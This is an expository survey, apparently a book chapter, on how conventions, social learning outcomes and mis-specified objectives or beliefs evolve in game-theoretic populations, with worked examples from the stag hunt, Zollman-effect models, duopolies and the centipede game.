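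If growth is slow but q lies between the threshold and one minus the threshold, both conventions can persist side by side. Some regions may then earn 4 while others earn 3, and no agent at the border has a reason to switch.

### How long the change takes

Continuing errors can spread a convention across a graph even where best replies alone would stop spreading it. On a lattice where each agent has four neighbours, a square of four agents playing the risk-dominant action can survive, and each error beside it can lead another neighbour to switch to that action. Weidenholzer reports Ellison's later proof that the expected wait for the risk-dominant convention on this lattice grows only as 1/ε² as the error rate ε falls, whatever the size of the population.

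Lawrence Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993) studies agents on lattices who make a different kind of error. They follow the Boltzmann rule introduced for Q-learners, so errors that lose more payoff are rarer. Blume found that as the noise becomes small, the population still settles on the risk-dominant convention in the long run.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, worked out how long this takes on different graphs. For the stag hunt on a k-regular graph, their method assigns each set S of hare hunters the value

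cut(S) − (k/2)|S|,

where cut(S) is the number of edges between hare hunters and stag hunters, and |S| is the number of hare hunters. Edges across the border hold the change back, and the advantage of hare pushes it on. Imagine the agents switching to hare one at a time, in whatever order keeps the highest value along the way as low as possible. If Γ is that peak, the expected time grows roughly as exp(2Γ/T) when the exploration rate T is low. (On some graphs, a well-connected part sets a higher peak than the whole.)

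A block of s hare hunters on a ring has a border of two edges, so its value is 2 − s. The value peaks at 1 when s = 1 and returns to zero when s = 2, so two adjacent errors are again the tipping point. On a complete graph of 100 nodes, the value is s(50.5 − s), which peaks at about 638 near s = 25.

Part of this gap arises because agents on the complete graph add up payoffs from 99 games. The next table uses payoffs averaged over neighbours instead, which divides the peak by k.

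| Graph | Peak with 100 agents | Peak with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete graph | 6.4 | 625 |

At T = 0.2, a stag hunter surrounded by other stag hunters makes a mistake about 0.7% of the time. At the same T, the factor exp(2Γ/T), calculated with the averaged peak, is about 150 for the ring and about 10^28 for the complete graph of 100 nodes.

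Montanari and Saberi showed that the number of neighbours isn't the key property in determining how long the change takes, although Ellison's comparison might suggest that few neighbours make it fast and many make it slow. Agents on a three-dimensional grid and on a random regular graph can both have six neighbours. For the stag hunt, the peak on the grid stays below a fixed limit however many agents there are. On the random graph, the peak grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the time the change takes grows exponentially.

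On a grid, most of a large cluster's edges connect its own members, so hare hunters can expand steadily once they form such a cluster. On a random graph, even a large group has many edges to the outside, so stag-hunting neighbours keep leading its members to switch back to hunting stag. Adding enough long-range links to a grid has the same effect. If these links mostly join agents that are fairly close, only small, densely linked pockets delay the last stage of the change.

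A low peak harms a population that starts out playing stag, but it helps one whose risk-dominant convention is also the efficient one. The theory covers both cases because best replies depend on which action is safer, not on which convention gives everyone a higher payoff.

Temporarily raising the exploration rate can free a population from an inferior convention. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proved this for a population of Q-learners with no network structure that had settled on a wasteful technology. The method works in that case because the better technology also has the higher payoff when the population is evenly split. In the stag hunt, hare has the higher payoff under an even split, so the same method would push agents away from stag, the efficient convention.

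### How copying can select the efficient convention

Imitators compare the payoffs of different agents, rather than the payoffs of their own two actions as best-reply agents do. Imitation can therefore help stag hunting survive, much as it helped cooperators in the donation game, if agents can see a successful pair or cluster of stag hunters.

Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo gave the first result of this kind in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996). Their model has no fixed graph, and agents meet in new random pairs each round. In Weidenholzer's simplified version, agents who revise copy whoever earned most in the last round. Suppose everyone in a population of 100 hunts hare and two agents switch to stag by mistake. The two meet with probability 1/99, and if they do, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 3. Every agent who then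 revises switches to stag. Leaving the stag convention takes at least 50 errors, because with fewer errors at least one pair of stag hunters remains and earns the most, so the population settles on stag in the long run.

Copying alone doesn't produce this result. In the original model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, agents also effectively imitate, but they compare the average payoffs of the two actions after everyone has played everyone else. A few stag hunters in a large population then earn a low average payoff, so the population settles on hare.

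On a ring, the outcome depends on how far agents interact. In *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006) let each agent play the k nearest agents on either side and copy the highest earner among itself and these neighbours. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter always earns 3 from each of its 2k neighbours, or 6k in total. The most successful stag hunter visible to a hare hunter just outside a long block of stag hunters is k steps away. It has 2k − 1 stag-hunting neighbours, so it earns 4(2k − 1).

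| Neighbours on each side (k) | Best visible stag hunter | Any hare hunter | What the agent at the border copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | Hare |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | Stag |

With k = 3, six adjacent errors are enough to start the spread of stag. Undoing the stag convention on a ring of 100 takes at least 17 errors, since every block of six must contain one. With k = 1, hare prevails in the long run. A pair of adjacent hare hunters survives among stag hunters and can grow through further single errors, but a pair of stag hunters among hare hunters earns too little and disappears.

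The remedy for k = 1 is to let agents observe some others beyond the immediate neighbours they play, as in *Contagion and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008). Suppose each agent on a ring plays its two neighbours and sees two steps in either direction. Three adjacent stag hunters earn 4, 8 and 4, and the hare hunters around them earn 6. The hare hunters next to the block can see the middle agent's 8, so they copy it, and stag spreads around the ring. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer proved for general networks that the efficient action is the only one that can spread in this way from a small group, as long as interaction is not too global and information travels far enough.

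This reverses Morris's conclusion for the same game. Only hare can spread from a small group when agents play best replies, but only stag can when agents have wider information and copy. Agents who copy do not work out whether stag would immediately earn them more. A hare hunter at the edge of the block of three earns 6. Switching to stag cuts this to 4 at first, but the hunter gains once its other neighbour switches too.

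### The royal family

A group can also abandon the better option when an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what its neighbours choose. For example, doctors choosing between two treatments learn from their colleagues' results as well as their own, but a patient's recovery doesn't depend on which treatment other doctors use. A treatment produces new evidence only while someone uses it, so if every doctor abandons the better one, they stop getting the evidence that could correct their mistake.

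Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal set out the standard model in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998). Agents on a graph choose repeatedly between options of uncertain quality, see their neighbours' choices and results, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They always take the option that currently looks best and never experiment for the sake of later rounds. Bala and Goyal proved that all agents on a connected graph end up with the same long-run payoff, because an agent who did persistently worse than a neighbour would notice, but this may be the payoff of the worse option.

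A "royal family", a small group that everyone observes, illustrates the risk. Suppose a familiar option succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 60% of the time. Agents don't know whether the new option's success rate is 60% or 40%, and they initially give the higher rate a probability of 0.6. The new option then has an expected success rate of 52%, so everyone tries it. Each success multiplies the odds that the rate is 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

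Suppose the agents stand in a line, and each sees its own result, those of its two neighbours and those of a royal family of five. The chance that all five family members fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they do, even an agent whose own trial and both neighbours' trials succeed sees at least two more failures than successes. Its belief in the higher rate falls to 0.4 or less, and the success rate it expects falls below one half. Everyone therefore returns to the familiar option after one round, so nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. The chance that the whole family fails doesn't shrink as the population grows.

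Without the royal family, an agent sees only three results. Some agents will still stop after bad luck, but in a large population others will have good luck, continue, and eventually persuade their neighbours with their results. Bala and Goyal showed that an infinite population of this kind can learn the truth with certainty if its members' initial beliefs vary suitably. The extra links to the royal family do harm because they lead everyone to make the same mistake at the same time.

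### Zollman's simulations and a calculation

Kevin Zollman studied this problem in scientific communities in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his simulations, a small group of scientists chooses between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts by assigning a random probability to the new method being better. In every round, those who think the new method is probably better use it, and all update their beliefs using their own and their neighbours' results. A run fails if everyone gives up on the new method even though it is better.

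Zollman compared a ring, a wheel (a ring with a hub linked to everyone) and a complete graph. The ring was the most reliable and the complete graph the least, but the complete graph reached agreement fastest. Among all connected networks of six agents, the most reliable also tended to have few links. Philosophers of science call this pattern the Zollman effect.

Suppose the new method is better, and let p be an agent's belief that it is. The agent's odds against it, (1 − p)/p, go up after failures and down after successes, but their expected value stays the same from one round to the next. Eventually the agent either becomes certain that the method is better, with odds against of 0, or gives up on it when the odds reach about 1. The probability of giving up must therefore be about equal to the starting odds, which is 67% for an agent who starts at p = 0.6 and 11% for one who starts at 0.9.

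On a complete graph, everyone sees the same evidence, so all beliefs rise and fall together. The group gives up on the better option when its most optimistic member does. Averaged over random starting beliefs, this gives a failure rate of about 1/(N − 1) for N agents, or 11% for a group of ten.

If the ten agents work alone, each has about a 69% chance of abandoning the better method or never trying it, but all ten do so in only 2.6% of cases. Isolation therefore makes total failure less likely but leaves most agents with the worse method. A sparse connected graph can reduce the risk of total failure while still letting the better method spread. Agents far apart collect fairly separate evidence at first, and any agent that persists with the better method eventually convinces its neighbours, who convince theirs.

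In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman modeled scientists who knew neither method's success rate and varied how strongly they held their initial beliefs. The success rates were 0.5 and 0.499, and each scientist ran 1,000 trials a round. Strong initial beliefs had much the same benefit as sparse links, because stubborn scientists kept testing a method after others would have dropped it. When the network was sparse and beliefs were strong, disagreement lasted so long that the group failed to settle on the better method in the time available. Zollman concluded that a group needs diversity of practice at first and must later lose it.

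### The narrow range of the Zollman effect

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that sparse networks do noticeably better only when learning is difficult because groups are small, each agent collects little data per round, or the two success rates are very close. In other cases, dense networks were faster and about as reliable.

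The size of the difference matters a great deal. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time and a scientist tries the new one 1,000 times.

| True success rate of the new method | Chance of fewer than 500 successes |
|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% |
| 0.51 | 25% |
| 0.55 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

When the better method's success rate is 0.501, a round of results is almost as likely to mislead as to inform, and a community that shares everything can easily abandon the better method. At 0.55, one scientist's first round nearly always shows which method is better, so it makes little difference who sees it. Network structure also matters less in large groups. The formula 1/(N − 1) gives a failure rate of only 1% for a complete graph of 100, which leaves sparse networks very little to improve.

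The objection narrows the conditions under which the effect occurs but does not refute the mechanism. It also makes the simulations a weak basis for advising real scientists, since nobody has shown that typical research problems fall in the difficult range. When two methods differ by as little as 0.001, choosing the worse one does little harm per trial.

### Learners who never explore for others

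Newer theory shows that groups with complete information can fail in a much wider range of cases, if "fail" means having any positive probability of settling permanently on the worse option. In the simplest example, a learner chooses between two options and always picks the one with the higher average so far. The better option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the learner starts with one trial of each. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then zero, and the worse option's average can never fall that low, so the learner never tries the better one again.

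Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether agents avoid this trap if each makes several decisions. An agent then has a reason to experiment early, because it can use the results in its later decisions. In their model, agents arrive one after another, see all earlier results, make m decisions each and leave. Trying an option slightly reduces an agent's payoff, and each agent chooses the plan that is best for itself given the evidence.

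Agents who experiment only for their own benefit may not experiment enough to settle on the better option. In the main model, for any fixed m and any starting beliefs, there is a positive probability that agents abandon the better option after a limited number of tries. The group's expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents. This holds whether agents care about the sum of their results, the best one or the worst one. Once the option's record looks bad enough, an agent has too few decisions to make up for what it loses by testing the option again, even though thousands of later agents would benefit from the test.

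The theorem depends on how long agents stay. Banihashem and colleagues note that agents who live forever can't fail in this way in related models, because each could eventually find the better option alone. Groups can also succeed without deliberate exploration if agents' circumstances vary enough that different options look best to different agents. A Q-learner with a fixed positive exploration rate keeps testing both options even without such variation.

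This model has no graph because every agent sees everything, so the theorem can't establish whether a sparser network would help. Banihashem and colleagues describe learning from a partial record as an important open question even when each agent makes only one decision. Support for the claim that sparser networks help still comes mainly from Bala and Goyal and from Zollman.

### What more links do

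When players in a coordination game choose best replies, dense links mostly preserve a group's existing convention, though a complete graph protects hare even more strongly than stag. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports simulations in which density and clustering favoured the efficient convention, while local, low-dimensional graphs favoured the risk-dominant one. Unequal degrees often sped up efficient coordination but made outcomes harder to predict. In some of these runs, raising the average degree alone hardly changed which starting points led to which convention, and mainly stopped groups from getting stuck between the two.

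When agents share evidence about uncertain options, extra links make them agree sooner. These links also reduce the number of separate attempts at the better option, which matters most in small groups with hard problems. Dense connections can therefore make a group of experimenters more vulnerable to a few unlucky results, even though they protect a group playing a stag hunt from a few errors.

The contrast is sharpest for links that carry only information. Seeing one step further lets stag spread on the ring of imitators, whereas seeing the royal family can stop everyone from using the better option in Bala and Goyal's model. In the stag hunt, an agent that earns 8 from two games has found a better convention, and its payoff involves no luck that could mislead observers. The royal family's five failures may be due to chance, but the more agents see them, the fewer will keep trying the option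 and be able to find that out.

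## When an agent that maximises the wrong thing earns more

Agents who settle on hunting hare, or who give up a good treatment too early, try to maximise their own payoff and fail. But an agent that maximises something else can earn more than agents that maximise their own payoff, because its objective changes how they treat it. This effect can occur without network structure, and most of the theory assumes a well-mixed population.

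### Selection among objectives

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the standard method for studying this effect in 1992. Economists call it the indirect evolutionary approach, because selection acts on objectives and only indirectly on behaviour. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) explain that preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness governs which preferences spread. In the short run, objectives stay fixed and agents settle on an equilibrium in which each does what is best by its own objective. In the long run, objectives spread according to the material payoffs their holders earn.

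McAvoy and colleagues study fairness-minded learners that compete on the same two timescales, and they distinguish two effects of a mis-specified objective. The agent no longer makes the choice that would earn it the most, which directly lowers its payoff, but its opponent also reacts differently, which can indirectly raise it. The objective spreads if the indirect gain exceeds the direct loss.

### A duopoly with a committed firm

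Suppose two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so its most profitable reply to q₂ is (12 − q₂)/2. Two correct agents, meaning agents that maximise their own profit, produce 4 each, so the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Suppose one agent's objective commits it to producing 6. A correct rival that recognises this agent does best by producing 3. The price is then 3, so the committed agent earns 18 and its rival earns 9. If the rival had stayed at 4, the committed agent would have earned only 12, so the direct effect of its objective is a loss of 4. But the rival cuts its output from 4 to 3, which raises the price by 1 and earns the committed agent 6 more on its six units. When two committed agents meet, however, they produce 12 in total and the price falls to zero.

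| Agent | Earnings against a correct agent | Earnings against a committed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 9 |
| Committed | 18 | 0 |

If a share x of the population is committed, committed agents earn 18(1 − x) on average and correct agents earn 16(1 − x) + 9x. These averages are equal at x = 2/11, or about 18%. Below that share committed agents earn more and become more common, and above it they earn less and become rarer, so the mixture is stable. At that share everyone earns 14.7 on average, compared with 16 before the first committed agent appeared.

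Economists call 6 the Stackelberg quantity, meaning the quantity a firm would choose if it could move first and let its rival respond. The committed agent gets this first-mover advantage even though both firms choose at the same time. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) note that mis-specified objectives typically succeed through a commitment of this kind, and cite a proof by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel that such results are generic.

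The final mixture depends on how agents with the new objective respond to each other. Suppose an agent maximises its profit plus a bonus of 3 for every unit it sells. Against a correct rival, it also produces 6 and earns 18. But two such agents respond to each other by producing 5 each, and they earn 10 each. A correct agent among them earns 9, so every agent ends up with this objective, and average earnings fall from 16 to 10.

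### Why rivals must recognise the type

The committed agent gains only because its rival knows its type. If nobody can tell the types apart and opponents produce m on average, a correct agent produces (12 − m)/2 and earns (12 − m)²/4 on average, while a committed agent earns 6(6 − m). The correct agent therefore earns m²/4 more at any mixture of types. When committed agents are rare, m is 4, and they earn 12 while correct agents earn 16.

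A committed agent may earn more even if rivals recognise it only some of the time. If rivals recognise a rare committed agent with probability p and otherwise produce 4, committing to 6 earns more than producing 4 when p exceeds two thirds. An agent committed to 5 earns 17.5 when recognised and 15 when not, so it comes out ahead when p exceeds 40%. Commitments closer to 4 have lower thresholds but gain less when recognised.

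Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied unobserved preferences more generally. According to the abstract of a working-paper version of *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, preferences for one's own material payoff are globally stable in a large set of environments when agents don't know each other's preferences. When agents interact in subgroups and do know each other's preferences, types that also respond to others' payoffs can displace types that respond only to their own.

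Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya extended the analysis in 2007. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, credit them with allowing every possible preference and varying how often agents observe each other's type. According to Wang and Wu, only efficient outcomes can survive when types are fully observable, whereas self-interested behaviour is robust when types are completely unobservable. Efficiency is still necessary for stability when types are almost fully observable, as is self-interested behaviour when they are almost unobservable.

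"Efficient" means that the players' total payoff is as high as possible. In the duopoly, two firms can do this by producing 3 each and earning 18. If every objective can appear, the population with the sales bonus is therefore not safe either. A newcomer could behave like the residents when it meets them, produce 3 when it meets its own type, and earn more than they do. Game theorists call this a secret handshake, after a 1990 argument by Arthur Robson.

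### Mimics and deception

Recognition lets an agent cheat by showing the signs of a cooperative objective, so that others cooperate with it, and then defecting on them. Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each agent in their model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its payoff more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sometimes deceives the other. The deceiver then sees the other agent's preferences and can make that agent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. In all other matches, both agents see each other's preferences.

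Deception doesn't restore self-interested play. Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost all games, every stable population plays efficiently in every match, even if deception takes little effort and always works. Two equally sophisticated agents still recognise each other, so they can still use the secret handshake.

Deception affects whether a stable population exists. In games where a player can punish an opponent by holding its payoff below the efficient level, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the lowest ratio, among all higher levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to the probability that it deceives the least sophisticated opponent. In the donation game with c = 1, defecting on a cooperator gains 1. If one extra level costs 0.3 and deceives half of the time, the ratio is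 0.6 and cooperation is not stable. If it deceives one time in five, the ratio is 1.5, and cooperation is stable provided every other level's ratio is also above 1.

Wang and Wu found that letting agents choose their partners is another way for efficient behaviour to survive when types are hidden. Purely selfish agents may get stuck in inefficient play, while agents that maximise the joint payoff may accept too small a share of it. The type that succeeds, which they call parochial efficient, values only interactions with its own type and maximises the joint payoff in them. Its members have no reason to stay with anyone else, so they leave and find each other. On average they earn at least as much as any competing type. Agents on a fixed graph can't find each other this way because they can't leave their neighbours.

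### False beliefs in place of a false objective

An agent that wants only its own profit can also commit itself by mistake. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020; last revised September 2025) extends the indirect evolutionary approach from objectives to models. A model is the set of beliefs an agent considers possible. The agent learns by choosing the belief in this set that best fits its experience, then does what that belief implies is best for itself. Selection depends on what agents with different models actually earn.

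The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcome y really occurs with probability f(y) and a belief gives it probability h(y), the divergence is

D = Σ_y f(y) ln[f(y)/h(y)].

The divergence is zero if the belief predicts the data perfectly and grows as the predictions get worse. An agent that meets two types of opponent weights the divergence for each type by how often it meets that type. In the long run, Bayesian learners concentrate on the beliefs with the lowest divergence, even if every belief they consider is false.

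Suppose the price in the duopoly now includes a little random noise. Correct agents know that each extra unit lowers the price by 1, and they learn from the prices they see that it would average 12 at zero output. A mis-specified agent is certain that each extra unit lowers the price by only a half. If it produces 6 and its correct rival produces 3, total output is 9 and the average price is 3. The agent can explain this price by estimating an average of 7.5 at zero output, because 7.5 − 9/2 = 3. Given this estimate, its best reply to a rival producing 3 is 6, so it keeps producing 6 and earns 18 on average. Its model predicts the average price exactly, so nothing it sees reveals the error.

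This false model can displace the correct one. If everyone holds the false model, each agent produces 4.8 and earns 11.5, but a newcomer with the correct model would earn only 10.2.

The model has this effect only if it excludes the true slope. If the agent also considered the true slope possible, it could learn that slope, behave like a correct agent and earn 16. He and Libgober point out that when agents know each other's strategies, adding false possibilities to a correct model never guarantees an advantage over the correct model alone, because the agent can always end up believing the truth.

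### Why errors that learn can do better than fixed errors

When demand starts at 12, the firm committed to producing 6 and the firm that misjudges the slope earn the same. Now suppose that demand starts at 6 half of the time. In this weaker market, correct agents earn 4 each. The committed firm still produces 6, which drives its rival out and pushes the price to zero, so it earns nothing. The firm that misjudges the slope revises its estimate of demand, produces 3 and earns 4.5. Averaged over both markets, correct agents earn 10 each, the committed firm earns 9 and the firm that misjudges the slope earns 11.25.

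A smaller fixed error could still succeed here, since a firm committed to 4.5 would average 10.1. He and Libgober constructed a game in which no fixed belief guarantees an advantage. It has three actions and two equally likely situations, A and B, and payoffs are probabilities of winning a prize. Correct agents learn which situation they are in, but an agent with one fixed belief can't, so it always answers a given action the same way. The table shows what such an agent can earn in an equilibrium that is bad for it, depending on how it answers action 3.

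| Agent | Situation A | Situation B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, against its own type | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 1 | 0.1 | At most 0.55 | At most 0.325 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 2 | At most 0.3 | 0.14 | At most 0.22 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mis-specified learner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An agent that answers action 3 with action 1 can get stuck in situation A, because a correct rival's best reply to action 1 is action 3. If the two keep repeating these actions, the agent earns 0.1. Even the highest payoff available in situation B wouldn't make up for this.

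The learner in the last row has what He and Libgober call an illusion of control. It believes its results depend only on its own action, and it considers two versions of this belief, each suited to one situation. The results lead it to the version for its situation. That version makes the Stackelberg action look best, so the learner gets the first mover's payoff in both situations.

He and Libgober proved that such a model exists whenever correct agents earn less than the Stackelberg payoff in at least one situation, provided there are finitely many actions and situations and agents can tell the situations apart from the results. The proof constructs the invading model by choosing the false belief needed for each situation, so it doesn't show that such models are likely to arise. He and Libgober acknowledge that their framework can't explain which errors first appear.

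### Where the correct model is safe

These gains all come from changing an opponent's behaviour, so they cannot arise in a single-agent problem, where results depend only on the agent's own choices. In the August 2022 version of the same work, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, He and Libgober proved that a correct model does at least as well as any other in the long run in such problems, unless there is an identification problem.

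An identification problem arises when several beliefs fit the data equally well but make different predictions about actions the agent isn't taking. For example, the doctors who abandon the better of two treatments can go on believing that it is worse, even though their model may include the truth. A colleague who is wrongly certain that it always works would keep using it and get better results.

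Agents with a correct model don't always learn faster either. He and Libgober cite work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which agents who start out unsure of the truth may converge more slowly than agents with a mis-specified model.

The correct model is also safe when agents can't recognise each other's type, at least if there is only one situation and everyone knows how opponents behave on average. All agents then face the same mix of opponents, and an agent with the correct model chooses the best reply to it. He and Libgober expect their main results to hold if recognition is frequent enough, but they don't calculate how frequent it must be.

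### Stability reversal

When agents learn, a model's success can depend on how common it already is. Suppose each of two partners invests 1 or 2. Productivity equals their total investment, apart from some noise, and each partner earns its own investment multiplied by productivity. Investing 2 costs an additional 5.5. If both invest 1, they earn 2 each, and if both invest 2, they earn 2.5 each. If only one invests 2, that partner earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and correct agents always invest 1. (The structure is He and Libgober's, with numbers that satisfy their conditions.)

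Mis-specified agents believe that productivity is b times total investment, minus 6, and they learn b from experience. In fact, productivity equals total investment. While mis-specified agents are rare, they nearly always meet correct agents, who invest 1. If a mis-specified agent invests 2, total investment and productivity are both 3, so it concludes that b = 3. It then believes that investing 2 is better than investing 1, whatever its partner does.

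Once mis-specified agents are common, they mostly meet each other, and both partners invest 2. Their total investment is 4 and productivity is 4, so they conclude that b = 2.5. With this lower estimate, investing 2 still looks best against a partner who invests 2, but no longer against one who invests 1, so they cooperate with each other and stop cooperating with correct agents.

| Who earns it, and against whom | Payoff when correct agents are common | Payoff when mis-specified agents are common |
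|---|---|---|
| Correct, against correct | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, against mis-specified | 3 | 2 |
| Mis-specified, against correct | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mis-specified, against mis-specified | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the first column, correct agents earn more than mis-specified ones against either type of opponent. In the second, mis-specified agents average 2.5 and correct agents 2. He and Libgober call this pattern a stability reversal. It means that a mis-specified model can do badly when few agents hold it and still be hard to remove from a population in which most do. He and Libgober proved that two fixed objectives can't produce a reversal, because what one type earns against another then doesn't depend on which type is more common.

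### Coarse reasoning in the centipede game

False beliefs about other players can have similar effects. In the centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop, for at most K turns. Each decision to continue adds g to the total payoff. But if a player continues and its opponent then stops, the player gets ℓ less than if it had stopped first, where ℓ is larger than g. Correct agents reason backwards from the end. The player with the last turn will stop, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. When two correct agents play, the first therefore stops immediately and both earn nothing.

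He and Libgober compared them with agents who assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at each of its turns, a kind of coarse reasoning that Philippe Jehiel introduced in 2005. Suppose K = 10, g = 1 and ℓ = 2, and such an agent moves first against an opponent who stops only at its fifth and last turn. The agent correctly observes one stop in five turns, but treats this as a 20% risk at every turn. Continuing then seems to offer an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 2, an expected gain of 0.4, so the agent keeps going.

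A correct agent that recognises a coarse reasoner also continues, then stops just before the coarse reasoner would. Averaged over both positions, the payoffs are:

| Agent | Against a correct agent | Against a coarse reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 5.5 |
| Coarse reasoner | 3 | 4.5 |

If y is the share of coarse reasoners, correct agents earn 5.5y and coarse reasoners earn 3 + 1.5y. These are equal at y = 75%, which agrees with He and Libgober's general formula for the stable share,

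1 − ℓ/[g(K − 2)].

The share of coarse reasoners rises with the length of the game and the gain from continuing, and falls with the loss from being stopped. The formula applies when g is greater than 2ℓ/(K − 2), so they always make up more than half of the population. As in the duopoly, neither type can eliminate the other. But here both types earn 4.1 on average, whereas a population of correct agents earns nothing.

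The prediction depends on the payoffs and on which equilibrium the population reaches. He and Libgober chose the equilibrium with the most continuation, but coarse reasoners might also stop immediately, never see how opponents would have continued, and earn nothing. In a variant called the dollar game, a player always gets zero if the opponent stops. Correct agents earn more in this game at every population share, even in the equilibrium with the most continuation, so selection would remove coarse reasoning.

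### What assortative matching changes

Random matching rewards commitments that make correct rivals back down. If committed agents mostly meet each other, aggression hurts them. Let λ be the probability that an agent meets its own type for certain, with its opponent otherwise drawn at random from the whole population. For a rare type in the duopoly whose rivals recognise it, the most profitable fixed quantity is

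q = 6(1 + λ)/(1 + 3λ).

It falls from 6 at λ = 0 to 3 at λ = 1. At λ = 1/3 it equals 4, the quantity that correct agents produce anyway, so no fixed commitment gives an advantage. (Assortment can also help some objectives survive unrecognised, including that of Homo moralis, which combines self-interest with a moral concern.)

Learning makes it harder to predict which error benefits the firm that makes it. He and Libgober's 2022 version studies firms that receive private, partly correlated signals about demand and have to learn how strongly the price responds to output. A firm with projection bias overestimates how similar its rival's signal is to its own. When its signal is high, it expects the rival to produce a lot and push the price down. The price turns out higher than expected, so the firm concludes that output hardly affects the price, and it produces aggressively. Correlation neglect,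 the opposite error, leads a firm to overestimate the effect and produce less.

With random matching, firms with a small amount of projection bias earn more than firms with the correct model. When firms meet only their own type, those with any amount of correlation neglect earn more than those with the correct model. These advantages disappear if firms already know how the price responds. Projection bias then only makes a firm with a high signal cautious, because it expects its rival to produce a lot. Assortment alone therefore can't determine which bias will spread.

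This example also partly answers the objection that the invading model in the general proof was constructed to suit the proof, because projection bias is a familiar psychological error. He and Libgober proved that, for some mixtures of markets with different price responses, no fixed belief can invade the correct model, but some degree of projection bias combined with learning can.

More assortment doesn't always help a given model, either. In another example from the 2022 version, correct agents earn 0.25 each. Mis-specified agents earn 0.2 against them and can earn 0.4 against each other, but only if they are optimistic about cooperating. When they are rare and cooperate with each other, they average 0.2 + 0.2λ, which exceeds 0.25 once λ is above 0.25. But their optimism comes from misreading their matches with correct agents. As they meet their own type more often, a pessimistic belief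 fits the results better, and at a λ of about 0.56 they stop cooperating and fall back to 0.2. The mis-specified model therefore beats the correct one only when λ is between 0.25 and about 0.56.

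## How the time over which success is counted decides which learning rule survives

In the previous section's models, agents reach an equilibrium before selection compares their payoffs. If selection acts sooner, an objective that benefits an agent only after its partner has responded looks like a loss. McAvoy and colleagues worked out how much time such an objective needs by having two learning rules compete and varying the selection horizon, measured in learning steps.

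### Selfish learners and team learners

Each player in their model plays a repeated game with one fixed partner, and after each round there is a 99.9% chance of another. The player uses a memory-one strategy, which consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, is one such strategy.

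Players learn by local search. At each step, a player considers changing one of its five probabilities by a random amount of up to 0.1. A selfish learner makes the change if it would raise its own payoff against the partner's current strategy.

The rival rule, fairness-mediated team learning, has two objectives. One is the total payoff of both players, and the other is to make the gap between their payoffs, d, as small as possible. At each step, a team learner pursues the total with probability

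ω = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and equality otherwise. The number σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, a team learner always pursues the total when payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and does so only 1% of the time when it is 0.3.

McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each pair started with random strategies and continued until neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. When one player was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating.

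If both players start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to increase the total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff, and the resulting gap activates its equality objective, which stops it from cooperating with a partner that doesn't cooperate in return. The team learner therefore tends towards conditional cooperation, which changes the selfish partner's best strategy.

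Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the exact condition for players who respond only to the other's last move. Let r be the probability that such a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. If the partner raises its long-run rate of cooperation by some amount, the player's own rate rises by r times as much. The partner pays c and gets back br for each unit, so cooperating pays if

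r > c/b.

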